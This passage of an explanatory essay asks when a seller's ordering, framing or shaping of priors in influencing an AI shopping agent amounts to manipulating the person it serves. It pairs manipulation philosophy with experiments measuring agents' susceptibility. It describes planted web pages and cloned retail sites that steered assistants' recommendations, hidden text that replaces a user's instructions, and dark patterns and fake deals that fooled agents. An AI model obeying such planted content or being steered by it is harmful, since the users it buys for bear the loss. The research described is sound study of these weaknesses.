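# When influencing an AI agent counts as manipulating the person it serves

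## A person, an AI agent acting for them, and someone who wants to sway it

An AI agent is an AI system that makes choices and takes actions, such as purchases, on a person's behalf. Suppose Ana tells hers to buy good headphones for about $130. Before choosing, the agent reads pages that other people wrote and arranged, and some of those people earn money if it picks their pair. They can put that pair at the top of a list, word a fact to their advantage, or shape the agent's expectations of a brand before it sees any offers. Philosophers have debated since at least the 1970s when this sort of influence is manipulation, but they had human targets in mind. In their usual examples, the person being influenced also makes the choice and lives with the result. In Ana's case, the seller influences the agent, which makes the choice, and Ana lives with the result.

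Ana is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. A third party is anyone other than the principal and the agent who tries to affect the agent's choice, such as a seller, a platform or a publisher. These terms come from agency law, the law about people who act for others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that this law deals with three players. The agent's mandate is what the principal asked it to do and what she evidently wants from it. Ana never said that she would rather not pay $20 extra for an identical pair, and she shouldn't have to say so. Instructions covering every contingency would be cumbersome to write, which is one reason *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues for a general duty of loyalty to fill the gaps.

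According to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), the 2026 holiday season is the first in which shoppers can easily get an assistant, such as Meta's Muse, that both hunts for deals and completes the purchase. Angelo (2026), in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, noted that the security firm Cheq recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days after Muse and similar products came out, though agents remain a small share of total traffic. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Most shoppers let AI find the product and then click "buy" themselves. Even then, if Ana buys whatever her agent recommends, a seller can change what she buys by changing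 the recommendation.

### Between the request and the purchase

AP2 is a protocol that secures payments by agents. *Life of a Transaction*, part of its documentation, describes how a transaction usually proceeds when the user is present. She may first connect the agent to a digital wallet. She then gives it a task, and the agent deals with one or more merchants until it has assembled a cart that fits the task. She authorises the items and the merchant signs.

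*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) uses a mock online shop to study how an agent chooses what to put in the cart. The agent receives a picture of a results page with eight products in two rows of four. It must choose a good product of a given kind for someone who has named no particular requirements, judging what would suit a typical buyer. It compares the eight, writes out its reasons and adds one to the cart. In a second version, the agent receives a ranked list of product data instead of the picture. Ana's request is a little more specific because she gave a price, but "good" still leaves most of the judgment to the agent.

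Outsiders can influence that judgment in several ways. They can change the order in which options appear, or frame a fact differently without changing the fact itself. They can also shape the agent's priors, which are what it expects before it reads the offers at hand and can come from training, retrieved pages or stored memory. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), which measures how far a single sentence in a listing shifts an agent's choice, points out that the seller controls the wording and the platform controls the order. Control over priors is spread more widely. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, observes that one agent may combine a base model, a retrieval system, plugins and user memory from various contributors. A publisher who never deals with Ana or the shop can therefore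 still influence what her agent expects.

Both shopping experiments found that position and wording affect agents' choices, although Koen Pauwels, a marketing professor, told Marketplace that agents are typically more consistent and rational than people. Buecheler and colleagues compare an effective cue to a hidden discount. It makes the agent more likely to pick the product, as a price cut would, but no price changes and the buyer never sees the cue.

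For now, Ana usually still approves the purchase at the end, but her approval catches little of this. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase its agents make. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with something like a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* already provides for both arrangements. In its direct mode, the user sees the finished checkout and approves it. In its autonomous mode, she approves a set of constraints in advance, and the agent signs for the purchase. The protocol calls these signed approvals "mandates", which are much narrower than Ana's mandate to her agent. A signed record can prove that she authorised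 $129 for a certain pair, but neither mode requires anyone to show her the order of the list or the wording that swayed the agent's choice.

### Six cases

Lies are easy to judge, since few people would defend a seller who invents a test result. The six cases below contain no false statements. Buecheler and colleagues likewise stipulated in their experiments that every cue was true of the product.

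1. Order. A marketplace lists first the pair that pays it most. Nothing on the page tells the agent why that pair comes first.
2. Frame. A seller writes "9 out of 10 buyers keep it". A rival with the same return rate writes that one buyer in ten returns its pair.
3. Prior. A seller funds many favourable articles about its brand, all of them true. The articles find their way into training data and search results, and Ana's agent starts out favouring the brand.
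4. Data sheet. A seller publishes an accurate test of its headphones' sound and battery life, which bears directly on Ana's request for a good pair.
5. Kind steer. A charity that works to prevent hearing loss runs a comparison page that agents consult. It puts the pair with a volume limit at the top, without giving its reason, because it knows that agents lean toward the first option. It makes no money from this. Ana did not mention safety.
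6. Tie. Two pairs are equally good for Ana and cost the same. The marketplace has to put one of them first, chooses the one that pays it more, and the agent takes it.

Order, Frame and Prior don't specify whether Ana ends up with worse headphones than she would otherwise have had, because some accounts of manipulation make the verdict depend on that. Tie is defined so that she loses nothing. Kind steer uses the same method as Order but has a different motive. Data sheet is the control case, so any account that classifies it as manipulation is wrong.

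Some of these closely resemble nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences meant to improve other people's decisions. Robert Noggle discusses nudges in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate than when she mentions a 10% fatality rate. Similarly, a cafeteria manager can put the healthier food at eye level. Defenders of nudges reply that nobody can avoid this kind of influence, because the surgeon has to state the number one way or the other and something has to sit at eye level. The marketplace could offer the same defence of its list.

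Noggle answers with a man on a packed subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another. The man uses the crush to knock a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was bound to happen, and that does nothing to excuse this bump. By the same reasoning, the fact that some pair must come first does not settle whether the marketplace may sell first place. The comparison suits Order better than Tie, though. The man on the platform will be late for his interview, while Ana in Tie loses nothing. (The seller in second place does.)

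### Is it manipulation, and is it wrong?

Noggle separates the identification question, which is what influences count as manipulation, from the evaluation question, which is when and why manipulation is wrong. People conflate the two because "manipulation" is usually an accusation, but answering one does not settle the other. Someone might hold that the charity in Kind steer manipulates but is justified. Someone else might hold that Frame is not manipulation and still object to it, for example because it is unfair to a rival who reports returns plainly.

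Noggle gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. This seems both manipulative and justified. One way to reconcile these judgments is to call manipulation pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong to some extent but other reasons may outweigh that wrong. On that view, the interrogator should still prefer a straightforward method if one would work as well. A weaker view holds only that there is a presumption against manipulation, which some settings cancel altogether, such as a ball game, where players owe no apology for misdirection.

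A definition such as "wrongful influence" would settle half of the evaluation question without argument. The philosopher Allen Wood objects that moral argument should rest on facts about the situation that give reasons for condemning it, not on a loaded word. According to Noggle, most philosophers in the field share his preference. The two answers also constrain each other. If manipulation is every influence except rational persuasion and coercion, and if it is wrong in all circumstances, then no other influence is ever legitimate. Nobody who writes for Ana's agent could meet that standard, because they have to put lists in some order and word facts in some way, and those choices can influence the agent too.

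Answers to the identification question fall into a few families:

- Manipulation bypasses or undermines the target's reasoning, often by staying hidden.
- It is trickery that leads the target into a false belief, a misplaced emotion or some other faulty state of mind.
- It is pressure that stops short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail.
- It is either trickery or pressure, perhaps because both work by inducing a mistake.
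- It makes the target fall short in ways that typically go against her own interests, as the philosopher Anne Barnhill proposes.
- No definition captures every case, and influences only resemble the clear examples more or less closely.

### Coercion, persuasion and reprogramming

Jenkins and colleagues borrow working definitions from earlier research, in which coercion restricts a person's acceptable alternatives, persuasion appeals openly to their capacity for conscious deliberation, and manipulation covertly subverts or undermines their decision-making, often through some vulnerability. The Data sheet case looks like persuasion, if an agent can deliberate. None of the six cases is coercion. Amazon's decision to block agents such as Muse comes closer, since it removes options from the agent rather than swaying its choice among them. The definition of manipulation is a useful start, but it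 makes covertness essential, which is a disputed requirement. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, yet Noggle lists nagging among everyday manipulative tactics, along with guilt trips and exaggeration.

Writers on free will use "manipulation" for something far more drastic. In their thought experiments, a neuroscientist or a supernatural being reprograms most or all of a person's mental states, and the question is whether someone in a deterministic universe is any freer than the victim. Noggle calls this global manipulation and distinguishes it from the ordinary kind. A similar distinction applies to AI agents. Someone who retrained Ana's agent to serve a headphone maker, or hid text in a web page that replaced her instructions, would be taking over the agent. In the six cases, the agent keeps working on Ana's request. Even in Prior, where the influence can date back to training,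 the seller shifts one expectation about one brand. If these cases are manipulation, they are the ordinary kind.

### When the agent is the one swayed

Much of the writing on AI and manipulation concerns agents that manipulate their own users. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), for example, defines manipulation as the ability of large language models (the text-generating systems behind most agents) to influence their principals toward ends that do not maximise the principals' welfare. Jenkins and colleagues treat this as one of four coexisting problems that need different safeguards. The other three are people turning their agents on other people, attackers hijacking agents with planted instructions, and advertisers, platforms and toolmakers shaping what agents do, without hostile intent, through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives.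 Ana's six cases mostly concern influence by advertisers and platforms.

When an agent manipulates Ana, the usual theories need little adjustment. The agent bypasses her reasoning or tricks her, and she bears the consequences. In the Order case, the marketplace influences a program, and Ana's reasoning plays no part. She never sees the list, forms no false belief about it and feels no pressure, yet she may still get different headphones. It is unclear whether anyone can trick or pressure a program in the sense philosophers had in mind, or whether doing so would matter morally apart from the effect on Ana.

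The two cases also differ in who is at fault. Agency law's duty of loyalty directly covers an agent that manipulates its own user. But an agent may still be loyal when a well-worded listing sways it, since it was trying to find a good pair for Ana. If she has a complaint, it is against a marketplace or seller that never agreed to act for her, or perhaps against the company that built an agent so easy to sway.

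Both problems can occur in a single purchase. Suppose Ana asks her agent why it chose this pair, and it replies that nine buyers in ten keep it. The agent has now passed the seller's wording on to her, and if she approves the purchase because of it, the wording has influenced both the agent's choice and hers.

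## How much ordering, framing and priors change what AI agents choose

Researchers have measured the effects of ordering and framing closely by changing one thing about an offer in a mock shop and checking whether the agent's choice changes. There is less evidence on priors, which are harder to vary in an experiment. Most of the models in these studies came out in 2024 and 2025. The newest with detailed results are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Jev, which Buecheler and colleagues tested in July and September 2026, respectively. Agents that run on later models may behave differently.

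### Ordering

Allouah and colleagues filled their mock shop with real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, they generated 500 random versions of the results page. In each version, they shuffled the eight products, changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and gave some of them tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Because the positions were random, if a product was chosen more often in one slot than in another, the slot caused the difference. The shopping agents were three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

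To separate the influences, the researchers fitted a conditional logit, a standard economic model of how a chooser picks one option from several. It gives every product a score, U, which adds up contributions from its row, column, tags, price, rating, number of reviews and the product itself. The chance that the agent picks product j out of the eight is then

exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_8)]

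If the eight products are identical, only position affects the choice. Claude Sonnet 4 then picks the second slot of the top row 27% of the time and the first slot of the bottom row about 3.4% of the time, while an agent indifferent to position would pick each slot 12.5% of the time. These percentages come from how much each position changes a product's score. The top row adds 1.224 compared with the bottom row. Compared with the fourth column, the second adds 0.557 and the first subtracts 0.297. The second slot of the top row therefore scores 1.781, and the first slot of the bottom row scores −0.297. A slot's share is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all eight slots, which is about 22.02. For the second slot of the top row, exp(1.781) is about 5.94, which gives 27%.

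| Claude Sonnet 4, identical products | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Bottom row | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |

All three models favour the top row, but their column preferences differ. GPT-4.1's coefficients imply that it picks the top left corner about 37% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 picks that slot slightly less often than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash leans toward the third column of the top row, which it picks about 20% of the time. The best slot for a marketplace to sell therefore depends on which model is shopping.

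Telling the agent to ignore position barely reduced its effect. Position also mattered in the list version of the shop, where Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. Between the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the official release, its preference flipped from the bottom row to the top, a far larger change than the instruction produced.

Some of this preference for products near the top may be sensible. Real shops often put suitable products first, and an agent in the mock shop could not know that the order was random. Still, a marketplace can easily steer an agent that keeps favoring those products after being told not to.

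In the Order case, the page doesn't disclose to Ana's agent that a seller paid for first place. Results for tagged products suggest how much a label would change the agent's choice. A "Sponsored" tag lowered a product's chance of selection from 10% to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the logit model's scores, the drop with Claude Sonnet 4 was about a ninth of the gain from moving from the bottom row to the top. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose choices depend less on row, it was about three-quarters. So a paid slot usually remains worth having even when a label discloses the payment. The platform's own "Overall Pick" tag had a much larger effect, raising the same 10% to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

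The effect of position is easier to judge in money. Allouah and colleagues calculated how far a seller that moved up a row could raise its price without losing sales. The seller could roughly double its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and raise it by about 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Buecheler and colleagues found much smaller effects. They showed an agent two identical products and raised the price of the first until the agent chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point, which they call a price-equivalent, was 1.0% for GPT-4o and 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, or less than $2 on a $130 pair of headphones.

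The two experiments put agents in different situations, which probably explains much of the gap. One offered two products that were identical except for price, so an attentive shopper would take the cheaper one. The other offered eight products that differed in brand, rating and reviews, which makes a higher price easier to justify and position more likely to affect the choice. The models were also about a generation apart. The doubling is an extrapolation, because the mock shop varied prices only moderately around their real values.

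At equal prices, every model that Buecheler and colleagues tested chose the first of two identical products nearly every time. That is almost exactly the Tie case, so the marketplace's order would decide the sale. With GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the second seller could win the sale by cutting its price by a couple of dollars. Order had a larger effect on weaker models. For GPT-4o mini, first place offset a 14% price difference, and Amazon's Nova Micro still favoured the first product when it cost 80% more. The effect was also stronger when a model saw the two products as a screenshot. It then chose the first every time at equal prices and 78% of the time with a 30% price gap, compared with half the time for an agent that followed price alone.

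### Framing and other cues

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, always picked headphones described as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" over an equally priced rival without that line. It was almost as keen on headphones whose description mentioned a printed serial number on the housing, which it picked 99% of the time. Judged by how often they win, a boast and a serial number look equally persuasive. Buecheler and colleagues developed the price-equivalent to tell such cues apart. For a sentence in a listing, it works like this:

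1. They take two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and add the sentence to one of them.
2. They ask the agent which product it would recommend to a customer. The agent answers only "Left" or "Right".
3. They raise the price of the product with the sentence in steps, up to 26% above its rival. At each price they ask 24 times, placing the sentence on each product and in each slot equally often, so that neither can explain the result.
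4. They find the premium at which the agent picks the product with the sentence only half the time.

A sentence's price-equivalent is the smallest price premium, in percent, at which the product with the sentence gets half of the choices or less. Testing one sentence takes 1,152 trials, using six pairs of products at eight prices. The whole audit included 113,472 trials with seven models, on headphones and coffee machines.

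For GPT-4o, the best-seller line was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8%, or about $26, and the serial number 2.0%. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the pair marked "Only a few left in stock" in 95% of trials, but that line was worth 1.6% of the price.

The wording in the Frame case comes from this experiment. GPT-4o would accept a 22.3% higher price, about $29 on $130, for the pair with the "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" version. Other changes of form did nothing. It was indifferent between "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers", and between a rating of 4.8 out of 5 and one of 9.6 out of 10. Relevance mattered too. A recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, while one from coffee experts was worth 21.6%. (A recommendation or a sales figure can also carry information about the product, so only the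 reworded facts isolate presentation.)

The exact percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Across four phrasings of the customer's request, the value of the favourable return wording ranged from 14.0% to 19.3%. The best-seller line was worth 10% on one pair of headphones and more than 26% on another. Buecheler and colleagues advise trusting the rough size of an effect and the broad ranking of cues, and little else.

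Models also differ greatly. The table gives price-equivalents for headphones, in percent. The researchers ran Jev in September 2026 and the others in July.

| Model | Best-seller line | Expert recommendation | "9 out of 10 keep it" | Few left in stock | First place, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 19.8 | 22.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 0 or less | 1.2 |
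| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.4 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Nova Micro | over 110 | 1.9 | over 110 | 1.2 | 80 or more |
| Jev | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If Ana's agent ran on Llama-3.3-70B or Jev, the seller in Frame would gain nothing from its choice of words. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the seller could charge about $10 more. The scarcity line backfired with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose that product in only 19% of trials at equal prices. Jev returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, and most cues had little effect on it. But a stronger claim, "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers", was worth 15.4% even with Jev.

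A cue can have a strong effect and still have a low number in the table. In a simple version of the model, a cue adds δ to a product's appeal, and each extra percent on the price subtracts λ. The two balance when the premium equals δ/λ, so an agent that cares a lot about price will show a small price-equivalent even for a strong cue. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the expert-recommended headphones 75% of the time at equal prices, but a 1.6% premium was enough to cancel that preference. Nova Micro hardly reacts to price, so its figure of more than 110% reflects that indifference more than the strength of the cue.

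Ordering and cues also reinforce each other. For GPT-4o, the expert recommendation was worth 25.7% when the product came first and 13.1% when it came second, a difference of about $16 on Ana's headphones. A seller that controls the recommendation therefore has good reason to pay the platform for the first position.

### What sellers can do with this

Sellers can exploit these effects without knowing the figures by having another AI system write their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues recorded how often an agent bought each of eight products over 200 trials. They then picked one product and gave a second model the page, the product's features and every competitor's market share. They told it to make the description more appealing to the buying agent without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. They then ran the same 200 page layouts again with the new description.

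On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a single rewrite made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product category and model. In the rest, the effect could be very large, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

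Buecheler and colleagues found that choosing the right claim matters more than polishing the wording. Across twelve truthful rewrites of one description with the same facts and cues, its price-equivalent for GPT-4o ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. When they picked the strongest of nine cues for each product and tested it again, it beat the average of the nine by 13.3 points. They found no sign that cues from different families cancel out when a seller combines them, though their test was too small to rule out moderate interactions.

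The company running the agent may not notice that an item's wording has influenced the agent's choices. Buecheler and colleagues cite a 2024 study of recommendation systems built on language models, in which changing only an item's title could raise its exposure while the system's overall performance hardly changed.

### Priors

The price audit deliberately cancels out brand preferences by attaching each sentence to both products in a pair equally often. The mock shop run by Allouah and colleagues leaves them in. With the same eight fitness watches in shuffled positions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it only about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands, including Amazon Basics, were never bought. Since the models saw identical offers, the difference in Fitbit's share must come from the models. But it could reflect how heavily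 each model weighs price and ratings as well as its prior expectations about Fitbit, and the experiment doesn't link it to anything a seller did.

Different agents may still share favourites. According to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that when one agent chose a product, at least one other chose it too 73% of the time. More specific customer needs changed some picks. If the overlap comes from shared expectations, a publisher who shifts them reaches the customers of several agents at once, but the agents would also overlap if the products were good.

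There is more direct evidence that web pages can sway an agent's recommendations. In 2024, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr showed that specially written pages could make commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. Buecheler and colleagues recount that the result resembled a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller had a reason to write such pages but recommendation rates fell for all products as more sellers did so. Those pages were attacks on the assistant, whereas the articles in the Prior case are ordinary journalism or reviews with true content. The result therefore shows only that content from outside the shop can affect an agent's recommendations.

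Fraudsters seem to be using the same method. ChatGPT's shopping answers have included links to clones of retailers' websites, including those of Dunelm and Russell & Bromley, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*. Anna Jones of Ask Silver, which documented the fakes, suspects that someone deliberately planted pages where ChatGPT would find them, though this is unproven. Russell & Bromley lost its standalone site after Next bought it in 2026, so its fakes no longer had a genuine site to compete with. The company Podqi found that over 18% of chatbot answers pointed to fraudulent or invalid websites, according to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026), but that figure includes addresses that are merely wrong as well as scams.

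Stored memory is another source of priors, and the mock shop offers indirect evidence of its effect. When Allouah and colleagues told agents in a line or two to ignore position and prioritise price, the agents became much more sensitive to price and paid less attention to the "Overall Pick" tag. A saved note that Ana likes bargains, or trusts a certain brand, would also reach the model as text and might well have a similar effect. If so, anyone who can add notes could influence purchases long after writing them.

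### Are people any harder to sway?

If people responded to these cues as agents do, Ana would lose nothing by sending an agent in her place. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared agents with people in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. Their software, ABxLab, intercepts a shopping site's pages and edits them before an agent reads them. The agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and must put the better product in its cart. On some trials, ABxLab adds a line to one page, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a notice that a newer version exists. The team ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They also recruited 30 people to make 1,500 choices between the same pairs.

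Viewing order shifted people's chance of choosing a product by 4 percentage points, a better rating by 5, a lower price by 9.4 and the added lines by 9.9. The largest shift among the agents was more than 90 points. MIT Media Lab, where much of the team works, notes that the added lines shifted agents' choices even between otherwise identical products. The group's earlier research on nudges also found that language models were more sensitive than people.

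Part of this gap comes from the agents' strong response to price, which is hardly a weakness. An agent that nearly always takes the cheaper of two similar products is doing what most customers want. The gap also partly reflects comparing thirty people with one model, since people's differing tastes partly cancel out in an average while a single model makes much the same choice each time. The agents' stronger response to order and to a line of sales copy is harder to justify.

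*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users toward what the designer wants, whatever the users intend. For example, an agent asked to buy a bouquet might find premium shipping already ticked. In 600 such tasks on purpose-built sites, six agents fell for the pattern between 60% and 79% of the time, compared with 31% for people. The agents were able to do the shopping, since they succeeded at least 98% of the time on versions of the same sites without the dark patterns.

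The gap between people and agents depended on the type of design. People fell for messages about what other customers were doing 18% of the time, while agents fell for them 60% to 94% of the time. People fell for designs that slipped extra items or charges into an order in 55% of cases, slightly more often than the best agent did. Cuvin and colleagues report that larger models and longer reasoning made agents more susceptible, though in their comparison of named models, GPT-5 fell for fewer patterns than the older GPT-4o. Many of these designs are openly deceptive, so they are harsher than anything in Ana's six cases.

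Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reported that nine AI models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. The test dates from November 2026, which suggests that gullibility has not disappeared with time. But Claude Opus never bought the fake deal, which suggests that gullibility isn't inevitable.

### From mock shops to real ones

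The price audit only asks an agent to choose between two products in one word, and the mock shop has no product pages for an agent to open. Buecheler and colleagues acknowledge that in a live shop their cues would compete with search, reviews and many more steps, and that they measured susceptibility under clean conditions and did not try to predict real purchases. They tested only durable consumer electronics, so a sentence that makes an agent more likely to choose a pair of headphones may have little effect on its choice of hotel room.

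Real shopping could weaken or strengthen these effects. An agent that reads fifty reviews might give less weight to one sentence in a listing. But reading takes time and computing power, so agents may skip some of it. Wadi and Ma of McGill University gave eight models a simulated shop where inspecting a product's details had a cost. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* that the models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when inspection was costly and the instruction was vague. Ana's request is vague too, and an agent that opens only a few pages depends more on whoever decides which pages come first.

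Competition among sellers could also change the size of these effects. The audit adds a sentence to one product and nothing to its rival, or words the same fact favourably for one and unfavourably for the other. If every seller advertises a best-selling model, the claim no longer distinguishes any of them. Allouah and colleagues rewrote only one listing at a time, and they note that the gains could grow or shrink if many sellers rewrote theirs at once.

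For now, agents' incompetence may harm shoppers more than influence does. Visa tested shopping agents on tasks such as buying a TV, and they failed nearly half the time (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). Agents built on Gemini and Muse did best. Wahba describes the 2026 holiday season as more of a dress rehearsal than a debut, so there is not yet much real spending to show how far sellers have adapted to agents.

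The mock-shop figures don't measure what Ana loses, either. When two products are identical and the agent picks the more expensive one, the loss is the difference in price. A price-equivalent of 22.3% is roughly how much extra a seller could charge GPT-4o's customers before losing its advantage, but a seller might charge nothing extra and just sell more. When the agent chooses among eight different products, the loss is harder to identify. Position in the top row affects which watch the agent buys, but Allouah and colleagues gave their agents no particular customer, so there are no customer preferences to compare the choice against.

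## Who is the target: the agent, the person, or both

The experiments on ordering and framing measured changes in what an agent chooses. In most philosophical accounts, manipulation involves a change in someone's mind, such as a false belief or a decision made with too little thought. In the Order case, Ana may be asleep when her agent reads the list, so anyone applying these accounts must first decide whose mind to examine.

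Suppose a seller influences the AI agent that serves Ana. There are three ways to understand who the target is. The agent may be the target, and Ana the victim of what the seller does to it. The agent may instead be part of how Ana makes decisions, so that influencing it is a way of influencing her. Or it may be part of her circumstances, like the layout of a shop, so that the seller manipulates her situation rather than her mind.

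### The agent as the target

A seller in the marketplace can manipulate the agent only if the agent has beliefs or at least responds to reasons, because otherwise it has no reasoning to distort.

On a functional view, whether an AI agent can itself be a target depends on what it does, not on what it is made of. A state is a belief, on this view, if evidence produces it and it combines with goals to guide choices. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, take a similar approach to agency. They look for a system's capacities to represent its surroundings and options, pursue goals, attach expected values to options, choose between them, plan, learn from surprises, and do all this without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees.

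Ana's agent has most of these to some degree. It represents the headphones on the page, has the goal of finding a good pair for about $130, and compares them. It may also respond to relevance, as GPT-4o did when it gave audio experts far more weight on headphones than on coffee machines. But the wording of a return rate also swayed GPT-4o. A functionalist can say that the agent can be manipulated because it responds to reasons, which a thermostat doesn't, but does so imperfectly.

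On the functional view, an agent can also easily count as deceived. Biologists say an orchid deceives a male wasp by mimicking a female, without having to settle what the wasp believes. Similarly, a seller who invents a test result deceives the agent that buys because of it, since the agent has false information about the product and the seller profits from the error.

Deception and manipulation can occur separately. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) imagines a passer-by asking a grumpy man whether a street leads to the market. The man knows that it does, but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. Cohen argues that he lies without manipulating, because he pays no attention to how the passer-by thinks and has no plan for him. A seller who tests truthful descriptions on an agent until it picks the seller's product does roughly the reverse, because nothing in the listing is false but the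 seller has studied how to steer the agent's choice.

A sceptic thinks that talk of an agent's beliefs is only a convenient way to describe a program. A language model computes which text is likely to come next. When it writes that a pair is a good choice because most buyers keep it, it produces the kind of sentence that people write in product comparisons. On the sceptic's view, the agent has made no judgment that a seller could corrupt. Someone who exploits the agent's preference for the top row has found a quirk in a program, much like a gambler who finds a slot machine that pays out too often.

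Chai and Railton are sympathetic to machine agency, but they grant that most current systems remain "essentially token-prediction machines" (a token is a fragment of text). They add that these systems show some ability to generalise to new applications. However, greater skill wouldn't answer the sceptic, who can accept that a program solves hard problems and still deny that its internal states are about anything.

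The functionalist can reply that a description of neurons firing also leaves out judgment. The sceptic's description also fits a bare language model better than an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a capacity missing from a bare model may appear in the larger system around it. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for instance, models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably once explicit reasoning and verification steps were added. Ana's agent is such a system, with instructions, tools and perhaps saved notes, so it might have an expectation about a brand even if the model alone has none.

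But the functional view may imply that too many systems can be manipulated. Chai and Railton accept that a robotic vacuum cleaner has a modest form of agency if it learns a map of the room and turns itself on as dust builds up. Someone who sprinkles dust in a corner to lure it there would then be manipulating it, which seems absurd. A shopping agent is far more sophisticated because it reads claims and weighs them against one another, but these capacities come in degrees, so they don't establish the point at which manipulation becomes possible.

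Even if the agent counts as a target of manipulation, that doesn't settle whether Ana does too. She is like a client whose lawyer was misled. The lawyer's mistake doesn't by itself show that anyone manipulated the client.

### Operating something that is already a machine

Cohen distinguishes two senses of "manipulation". The older sense, from the Latin for "hand", is handling, as when an orthopaedist manipulates a fracture or a worker manipulates heavy machinery. The other is influencing someone's psychology, which Cohen calls "exclusively interpersonal or social". Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, likewise sets aside the manipulation of things such as violins and currencies and asks about the manipulation of people.

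In a later chapter of the same book, *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen connects the two senses. He argues that we call an influence manipulation when we see it as operating a machine, a metaphor he calls "mechanification". The metaphor picks out something odd about influencing a person, because people aren't machines, but it is literally accurate for Ana's agent. A marketplace that puts a pair in the slot the agent favours is operating a machine. On a plain reading of Cohen, the marketplace manipulates the agent only as workers manipulate machinery, and interpersonal manipulation needs a person as its target.

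Someone who wants to keep the agent as the target could answer that a machine can still respond to evidence or to something irrelevant. An accurate test of the sound helps the seller in Data sheet only if the headphones do well in it. First place helps the seller in Order even if they are mediocre. The agent is a mechanism in both cases, but only in Order does the influence work regardless of whether the pair is good. This preserves a useful part of the metaphor, though it drops the suggestion that someone has treated a person as a thing. (Cohen does not think that this suggestion always amounts to an insult. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, he denies that manipulation necessarily shows disrespect even to people.)

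In *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, Cohen also rejects the search for a strict definition. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept with ten criteria, none of them necessary. The more criteria an influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. In Order, some of the criteria apply to the agent and others to Ana.

| Criterion | With the agent as target | With Ana as target |
|---|---|---|
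| Kind of intention | The marketplace means to exploit a bias | It means to change what she buys |
| Intensity of intention | Depends on the marketplace | Depends on the marketplace |
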